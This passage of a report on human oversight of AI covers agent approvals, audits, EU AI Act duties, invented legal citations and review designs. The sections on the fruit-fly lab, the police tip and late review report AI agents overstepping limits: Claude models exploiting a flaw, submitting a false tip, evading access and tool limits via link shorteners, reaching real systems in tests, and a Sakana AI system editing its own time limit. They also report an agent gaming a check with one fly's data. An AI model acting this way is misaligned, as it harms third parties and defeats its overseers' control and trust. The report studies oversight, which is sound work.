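| Agent reports that it has finished | Find wrong merges and undo them, if the firm kept the deleted records | Discover, perhaps in time |
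| Billing system sends invoices | Find out that a client's confidential bill went to her daughter | Discover only |

If the manager spent two minutes approving each of the 412 merges, she would need almost 14 hours. If she only watched while the agent made ten merges a second, it would finish in 41 seconds. If she took 30 seconds to notice a problem and press stop, the agent would already have made 300 merges. If she read only the final report, she would learn that the agent had merged 412 pairs, but not whether they were duplicates.

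The easiest effective check is to review the matching rule, because that one rule determines all 412 merges. However, the rule looks sensible unless the manager thinks of families who share a name. The list of pairs makes the problem easier to see, especially if it shows dates of birth and puts pairs with different dates at the top.

### What an approval rate can show

If users approve nearly all of an agent's requests, they may seem to be clicking without reading. But a careful user of a good agent would also approve nearly all of them. In the notation used earlier, if *p* is now the share of requests that the user should refuse, and *d* and *f* count refusals instead of corrections, then:

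approval rate = 1 − pd − (1 − p)f

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which the user should refuse 20. These hypothetical users would produce very similar figures:

| User | Harmful requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and judges it correctly | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Refuses 20 requests at random | usually 0 | usually 20 | 98% |
| Catches half of the harmful requests | 10 | 0 | 99% |
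| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first two users have the same approval rate, although one stops every harmful request and the other stops almost none. The rate also depends on what the agent has to ask about. If 800 of the requests were harmless requests to read files, and the careful user let the agent read files without asking, her approval rate would fall from 98% to 90% without any change in her judgement.

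Some quick approvals are reasonable, since a change that takes one click to undo needs little study. Approving requests faster than anyone could read them would be better evidence of careless review, as would approving harmful requests that someone had planted. Even a conscientious user may miss some planted requests, though, because harmful requests are rare and attention fades.

### Oversight in a biology laboratory

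Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires a user to know what the agent can do and how it fails, observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. In the systems they have observed, developers concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. But the ability to pause an agent is little help to users who cannot tell when to do so.

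Their fieldwork includes a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary scientific tasks. In one task, an agent had to analyse how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly, then average those across the group. Its figures fell within the permitted margin, so it passed. When the researchers examined how it had worked, they found that it had used data from only one fly, which happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

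This output would count as correct under the formula for residual error, and a reviewer who compared it with the right answer would have found nothing to fix. But the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer for the next group of flies, so an audit of an agent has to cover its procedure as well as its result, at least when people will rely on the procedure again.

Reviewing an agent's steps can take far longer than reading the result. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read. An agent can summarise its own work, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

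The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quicker check for another task, in which an agent classified when a fly's leg was on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong early in the analysis. Passi and Singh recommend building live monitoring around a few cues like this one instead of a scrolling log of everything the agent does.

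A cue can still fail to reveal an error. The programming language Python numbers items from 0, while MATLAB numbers them from 1. An agent that overlooks this when moving data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program then runs without errors, and the two lines still alternate.

Passi and Singh use the term "steering" for the instructions and limits that people set before an agent starts. The researchers disagreed about how much of the scientific method to include in their instructions. A minimal version gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal version, but the maximal one cost more to run. Detailed instructions also require the researchers to do more of the thinking, and they can prevent only the mistakes that someone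 has anticipated.

Evidence from one laboratory can show that these failures happen and how a check on the output misses them, but not how often they happen or what share of them reviewers catch. The researchers were also unusually likely to find errors, because they were experts whose project was to look for them, while most people who use an agent have other work to do.

The evidence on live monitoring is weaker than that on auditing because the researchers examined runs only after they had finished. A plot that helps a scientist study a finished run may not help someone who has seconds to react.

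### A false tip to the police

Agents can also affect people who never agreed to use them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits in a webpage-fetching tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved.

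According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, indicating that it might have information about the case. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

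CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic notified them. That was 81 days after the submission. Most of the delay seems to have occurred before Anthropic discovered the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it, which would mean that Anthropic notified the police less than three weeks later.

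Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. This seems right for the false tip, but only because the recipient marked it as spam, not because of any check by Anthropic. If the tip had reached a detective, they could have spent days on it before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed.

Someone checking before the run could have prevented the submission, for example by forbidding the model to submit forms or by giving it saved copies of webpages instead of live ones. Once the model had submitted the form, nobody could stop the false tip from reaching the police, but an alert the same day could still have let them discard it before acting on it. The value of an audit depends on whether it finishes before the consequences spread.

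Checking quickly is difficult when there are so many records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier and more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions led to three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026, which the company found only after coming across that set in August.

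Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 380 years to read the flagged transcripts at five minutes each. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but a method that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time.

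Software can also intervene while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then investigate with the agent already stopped. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because that task was supposed to involve webpages.

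*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that after the October findings, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This restriction limits what the agents can do and does not depend on anyone watching them more closely.

### When late review is good enough

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is tolerable if the reviewer can still repair the damage. In the database task, the agent could archive the duplicate records instead of deleting them, so the manager could separate the six families the next morning. But the option to undo may expire. A firm that keeps archived records for 30 days cannot use them to repair an error it discovers after 81. Undoing a merge also gets harder as staff add information to the combined record, because someone has to work out which client each addition belongs to.

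Limited permissions reduce how much there is to repair. If the agent could merge only 50 pairs a day, it would make fewer than one wrong merge a day on average. The limit has to be set where the agent cannot change or avoid it. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 research system from Sakana AI that hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Claude similarly used link-shortening services to get around a limit without removing it.

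To reverse a merge, the manager also needs a complete record of what the agent changed. The database should automatically save both original records, since the agent's summary may omit the merge that went wrong. Someone must also know where all the records are, or a search can miss some, as Anthropic's first search did. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to the relevant logs before adopting an agent, because a supplier may be less willing to provide them after an incident.

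Emails, payments and submitted forms are hard or impossible to take back, so a person should approve them in advance. If the agent can reverse everything else it does, the person may get few enough approval requests to consider each one properly. In the database task, the manager would make two decisions instead of 412, one on the matching rule and a later one on the invoices for the merged accounts.

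## Legal duties to review and blame for missed errors

The manager in the database example could choose what to check before the agent acted, but in other settings the law requires a person to oversee an automated system or answer for its output. European legislation imposes such duties for whole categories of AI system, and courts enforce an older duty against lawyers who file citations that a model invented.

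### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

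- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also discuss Article 26(2), which requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the conditions of effective review, but they do not include time, unless "support" covers it.

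Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people who compare the same blurred photographs may still make the same mistake.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The lawyer's drafting tool would probably fall outside Article 14 even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that helps courts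 research and interpret the law, but not AI that helps a private lawyer.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises or that the person has agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

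A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve each decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court asked whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the score, even if an employee could decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR.

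The SCHUFA test depends on a person's actual influence on the decision rather than their signature, but influence does not guarantee accuracy. A bank employee who overturned one loan refusal in ten at random would help to show that people influenced the outcomes, but would probably make the decisions worse.

### No required detection rate

The AI Act requires the provider to document how accurate the system should be. It does not expressly require a comparable figure for the system and its reviewer together, so an organisation could describe its oversight in detail without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the rule on automation bias as a duty to display a notice. They argue this would not be enough because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements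 in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight is still hard to define and that compliance tests will probably be complex.

Legal cases usually concern a single missed error, which can be weak evidence that the reviewer was careless. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 30% of a certain kind of error and a reviewer who never reads the output misses all of them. The second reviewer is then only about three times as likely as the first to miss any given error. If an auditor planted ten such errors and the reviewer missed them all, the evidence of carelessness would be overwhelming, because a careful reviewer would do that only about once in 170,000 tests, provided her misses were unrelated.

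Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine the conditions of review, for example by checking the timestamps of reviewers' decisions for signs of inattention. Timestamps could expose someone who approved items faster than anyone can read, but they might not reveal much else, since average review times in the emissions experiment were the same for right and wrong judgements.

Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider of a hiring system promises that it will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system then picks four of ten men and three of ten women, a ratio of 75%. Choosing one more woman would have brought the ratio to 100%, and EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics than on context. A reviewer could reasonably accept or reject the selection, so a court would struggle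 to decide whether she had missed an error.

The Act also names the risk that reviewers will rely too much on a system's output, but not the risk that they will overrule correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may respond by designing systems that encourage reviewers to overrule too much, for example by displaying prominent doubts about each output. This would raise the false correction rate, harming deployers and people whose correct decisions were overturned. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred to tolerate human mistakes as long as power over decisions does not pass to machines. That aim is coherent, but it differs from minimising errors.

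### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. The promise of a human check reassures the public and shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the staff who use it.

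Suppose a benefits agency uses software that wrongly cuts off 10% of the people it assesses, and the public would never accept the software running alone. The agency assigns a caseworker to approve each decision, and the system is allowed to go ahead. If the caseworker catches 30% of the wrong decisions and never overturns a right one, 7% of the people assessed are still wrongly cut off. Adding the caseworker has let the agency operate with an error rate that it might not have been able to defend if the software had acted alone.

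An exemption in the AI Act carries a similar risk. Under Article 6(3), some systems in sensitive fields are not classed as high-risk, so Article 14 does not apply to them. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider itself decides before launch whether its system meets this condition, and that the exemption sets no standard for the review.

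Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to supply evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine that evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion warning that a human in the loop could not always serve as a corrective. The final Act's recitals do not include this warning.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides detecting errors. A person who loses her benefits needs someone who can explain why, consider her objection and reverse the decision. She may have information that neither the software nor the caseworker had, such as that she lost her job last month. Marco Almada has argued that the GDPR's right to human intervention should lead to systems whose decisions people can contest. A court can also question a named official about the decision.

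This reply has force even if the caseworker misses most errors on first reading. But people contest only the decisions they know about and dislike, so appeals will correct underpayments more often than overpayments. An agency can also appoint someone to hear complaints and reverse decisions without having a person approve every decision first. The value of letting people contest decisions therefore does not justify an approval step that catches few errors, and it would be a reason to spend some of the approval budget on appeals.

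### Invented citations in court

Legal duties to review AI output should work relatively well for court filings. Lawyers already have to check what they cite, looking up a ruling takes minutes, and judges can punish lawyers who fail to check. *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a US federal ruling, states that this duty is the same whether or not a lawyer uses AI.

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing rulings that ChatGPT had invented, and in June 2023 a New York federal judge fined them $5,000. The judge attached one of the fake rulings to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases then imported the fake ruling's text, with links from its citations to other fake cases, and took several days to remove it.

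Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps the main international count of decisions about such material. The count was 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

The quarterly number of decisions fell during 2026 from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth quarter. Part of this fall may come from delays in finding decisions. If these figures, which total 1,390, are grouped by date of decision, the other 944 decisions in the database must date from before 2026. But the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin would have found more than 200 of the older decisions after that. The figures for recent quarters could grow in the same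 way.

Charlotin himself attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before. The count cannot settle this, because it has no denominator. It depends on how many filings people draft with AI, how many of those drafts contain an invented citation, how many of those errors the drafters catch, and how many of the rest a court notices and writes about. Two hypothetical groups of lawyers could produce the same number of decisions:

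| | Careful lawyers | Careless lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share the lawyers catch | 90% | 20% |
| Flawed filings that reach a court | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share that a court notices and writes about | 40% | 50% |
| Decisions in the count | 400 | 400 |

The count also includes both lawyers and people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose. UNC Law Library reports that the database held 1,058 American cases in early June 2026, about 40% of which involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists only 18% of its British entries under lawyers and law firms. Some of the tracker's entries are only suspected cases, and Lee warns that the figures do not show which group makes errors more often.

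Researchers can measure the rate of invented citations by checking every citation instead of waiting for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in scientific papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals had stopped only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings would show how many invented citations survive review. Researchers would also need the drafts to learn what share the lawyers had caught.

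### Rulings from 2026

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (February 2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding 21 errors in her AI-drafted brief, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026). The court, in an opinion by Chief Judge Elrod, also found her answers to its questions evasive and misleading. Legal Newsline reports that she first denied using AI and that she might have avoided the fine by being candid.

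In November, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years. Her submission cited rulings that did not exist, were irrelevant or contradicted her argument. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the court thought a "cursory check" of its database could have exposed many of the errors. The lawyer accepted that she had not checked the document adequately.

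Both lawyers could have found at least the invented rulings with a simple search, so these were not failures of expertise. Checking whether a real ruling supports the argument takes longer, and lawyers who fear punishment may still not fix their errors properly. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit in which opponents exposed fabricated quotations in a brief. The lawyers responsible admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the rulings.

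### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

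A lawyer who files an invented citation is mostly a poor example of a crumple zone, because she could have caught the error by looking up the citation. She would be a better example if her firm gave her twelve minutes to review each memorandum and she missed a contrary ruling that takes an afternoon to find. The firm might discipline her for inadequate review and keep the same time limit for the next lawyer.

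Courts can hold lawyers to the same duty without treating them as equally to blame. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge fined two of them but not the third, the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

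### When liability improves checking

Some experimental evidence suggests that accountability can reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The small accuracy bonus that Beck and colleagues offered had no such effect. Neither experiment put anyone's career at risk, so they provide only indirect evidence about professional liability.

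A penalty gives a lawyer a reason to check only if she expects it to cost more than checking. Suppose that looking up the citations in a draft takes $100 of her time, that 5% of drafts contain an invented one, and that courts notice half of those she files. A $2,500 fine then costs her an average of $62.50 per unchecked draft, less than the cost of checking. If she would also lose $20,000 in fees and future work, the average rises to about $560, and checking is worthwhile. But if a better model invents citations in only 0.5% of drafts, the average falls to about $56, and she again has no financial reason to check. As with pay for accuracy, the penalty has to grow as errors become rarer to keep checking worthwhile.

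How strongly a fine encourages a lawyer to check a model's output depends on how often she thinks the model errs. If she believes that it never invents rulings, she will expect no penalty, however large the fine. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. Publicity about sanctions may have corrected such beliefs, but the number of decisions is not a measure of this effect.

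Courts could instead punish the failure to check, whether or not the draft was wrong. Florida's Supreme Court moved in this direction in May 2026, when it required filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. But if unchecked citations are right, nobody is likely to discover that the lawyer skipped the check. Without random audits, the rule will mostly catch people whose citations are wrong, as before. Leniency towards lawyers who confess encourages them to correct the record quickly, but it also makes skipping the check less risky.

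Fines also do little to deter people who can't or won't pay them. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered a Cleveland lawyer to pay $7,500 over four invented rulings. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing. She owed more than $647,000, mostly over a malpractice claim, so the fine may have made little difference to her. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely in November 2026 for this and other misconduct, which prevents her from filing more briefs.

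Even a penalty that changes nobody's behaviour can distribute the cost of an error more fairly. The Romanian lawyer's submission had taken up considerable court time. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge in a New York case ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. The payment compensated them for checking that he could have done much more cheaply himself.

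Legal scholars call the person who can prevent a loss at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". This is usually the lawyer when the error is an invented citation. If she misses an error because of an impossible quota, it is her firm, and if a confusing screen hides the error, it may be the software's provider. Laux and Ruschemeier find a mismatch between duty and control in the AI Act, which expressly makes providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, although deployers control workload and training. They argue that deployers should share the duty.

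In the earlier example of a $150 check that prevents $400 of harm, the firm skipped the check because customers and the public bore most of the harm. If the reviewer had to pay for the harm but could not change her quota, the firm would still save $150 by skipping the check, and the harm would continue. In theory, she could demand higher pay for the risk, which would shift the cost back to the firm. But she would need to know how many errors she was missing, and participants in the coding experiment were bad at judging this.

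## Review procedures that catch more errors

An organisation can also change its review procedure to raise the detection rate, lower the false correction rate or make each review cheaper. Most procedures that researchers have tested improve one of these but risk worsening another.

### Warnings and confidence colours

Adding a warning to the model's answer adds almost no time to the review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, tests a more specific warning than the usual notice about mistakes. The plan is for 50 physicians to diagnose six written cases in about 75 minutes. All of them can read ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contain deliberate errors.

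Half of the physicians also see a "nudge", which displays ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets above every recommendation. It also gives each recommendation a colour based on how confident three models are that it is right. The colour is red if their average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange in between.

The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can only make a physician more or less cautious in general. A more cautious physician would catch more errors but also change more recommendations that were correct. The colours could do better, because they might direct a physician's attention to the recommendations that are wrong. The registration contains no results, so it is not evidence that the nudge works. Even a positive result from this design would not show whether the accuracy figure or the colours had helped, because the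 same physicians see both.

The colours could also do harm if they are wrong. Suppose a physician catches 50 of 100 wrong recommendations without the colours. With them, she studies the red recommendations closely and catches 80% of the errors there, but she relaxes about the others and catches only 20%. If 70 of the errors are red, she catches 62 in total. If only 30 are red, she catches 38, fewer than before. In this example, the colours help only if more than half of the errors are red.

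Some evidence suggests that false reassurance does more damage than a false alarm. The British breast-screening readers described earlier found far fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested language models that looked for security flaws in code, so its results may not apply to people. When notes falsely described a missing safety check as present, the models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. Similarly, a wrong green label could lead a physician to skip the search, while a wrong red one might take her a few minutes to check.

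The trial may also make the colours look more reliable than they would be in a hospital. The researchers insert the errors themselves, and other models may easily detect a mistake added to a sound recommendation. A mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own is more likely to be one that the other models would make too, especially since one of the three models that rate confidence is GPT-5.1 itself.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

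A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person stop and think before accepting an answer. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose before they had AI. For machine advice, a common version is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) traces this design to anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by the first answer a person sees.

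The best-known experiment predates chatbots. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a suitable replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others met one of three forcing designs: they had to answer first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These are the shares who picked the right ingredient to remove:

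| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the three forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the AI's answer works better than a 30-second wait.

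Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that when it was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. If the same rates held with an AI that was wrong on 5% of questions, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. These estimates are rough, because the drop from 72% to 67% could partly be due to chance, but they show that a procedure that improves detection can still add errors when the model is rarely wrong.

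Participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. On average, though, people rated the forcing designs only slightly lower than the others when asked whether they would like to use the system often (3.62 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale), and that difference could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

Tests with language models have given weaker results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts from GPT-4o for five office writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before making a final judgement, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

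People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, significantly fewer than those who considered changes. But none of the three groups differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. In an adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had lower odds of a correct judgement than the group without questions, the opposite of the raw result. The questions did not significantly increase reported mental effort. Participants thought the questions about changes were more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most flawed drafts. An organisation that chose a design by asking its staff could therefore easily pick the worse one.

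Other evidence is also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-person experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing may have worsened automation bias. *From Tool to Teammate* reports that the trial by Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between clinicians answering before seeing the model's analysis and answering after.

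*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that clinicians who were right at first rarely switched to a wrong answer after seeing the model's suggestion, which is more encouraging about the risk of deference. Clinicians with AI assistance included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without it and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Clinicians who keep their first answers may resist the model's errors but also miss much of its help.

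A short delay at the right moment may be an easier way to make reviewers think. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation only when their trust in it was above 8 out of 10. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their final decisions. A 10-second wait before the recommendation, used when trust was low, did not help.

The lawyer could decide first by writing the whole memorandum herself, but that would take three hours and remove the reason for using a model. She could instead spend ten minutes noting whether she expects a court to enforce the clause and which rulings the draft should discuss. If the draft leaves out one of those rulings, she has found an omission she might have missed by only reading the draft. She should not show her notes to the model beforehand, because it may repeat her view, as it often did in the trial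 by Everett and colleagues.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Forcing makes each review slower, whereas routing reduces the number of reviews. The organisation accepts the model's confident answers automatically and sends the uncertain ones to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with statements drawn from Wikipedia, which people had to classify as true or false. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists.)

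In the first stage, 1,501 online participants judged 30 statements each. They could search the web, and they saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, then a leading model. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

This loss of effort did only modest damage. Participants did more harm by trusting their own information too much and overruling the model when it was right. They would have been more accurate if they had followed the model whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. Between those values, their own judgment improved accuracy. When the estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time.

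Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design several policies, then tested them on about 2,000 new participants:

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the model | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything and see the model's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The model judges everything | 73.3% | none |
| The model judges confident cases, people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
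| The model judges confident cases, people judge the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The last policy was the most accurate, and it took less than half as much human time as having people judge everything. Much of the gain came from fewer false corrections, because people could not overrule confident answers that were right. Showing people the estimate in uncertain cases made almost no difference, so an organisation that worries about anchoring could withhold it with little effect, at least for a task like this one.

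The method depends on calibration. A model's confidence is calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% chance of being right are right 80% of the time. GPT-4o's raw estimates did not have to be calibrated, because the researchers could correct them using thousands of statements with known answers. They sorted the raw estimates into 200 groups and replaced each estimate with the actual share of true statements in its group. A law firm would need a similar collection of expert-checked drafts, and would have to repeat the exercise when it changed models or took on a different kind of work.

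Suppose the firm accepts, without human review, 1,000 answers that the model rates as 95% likely to be right. If that figure is calibrated, 50 of the answers are wrong. If only 80% of such answers are right, 200 are wrong.

Confidence can also mislead when it is calibrated only on average. Imagine that 900 of the 1,000 answers concern routine contracts and are right 99% of the time, while 100 concern unusual ones and are right 59% of the time. Overall, 95% are right, as the model estimated. But 41 of the 50 errors are in the unusual contracts, which the firm should have sent to a lawyer. The firm would discover this only by checking calibration separately for each kind of contract.

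Even perfect calibration leaves confident errors unreviewed. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and letting it search the web. The share of statements sent to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and total accuracy would rise to 86.7%. People were right on roughly 62% to 69% of the uncertain statements, so they would make about 5 of the 13 errors left in every 100 statements, and the other 8 or so would be confident model errors that nobody had reviewed.

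Some of those errors were not mistakes by the model. The researchers examined 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the database, and in 12 of them the database was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. The forecast also assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. Still, it suggests that people contribute less under routing as models improve. With Sol, the best policy would be only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than having Sol judge everything.

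These participants were amateurs, and specialists might improve on the model in more cases. The policy also treated all errors as equally serious. A firm could instead have a lawyer review the cases where an error would be most serious, whatever the model's confidence, and check a random sample of the rest. If the model gives each of 300 sampled answers a 99% chance of being right, about three should be wrong. If 15 were wrong, the firm would have good reason to stop relying on the model's confidence.

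### Planting errors in the work

Routing reduces the number of items people see but does not show how well they review them. An organisation can measure this by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

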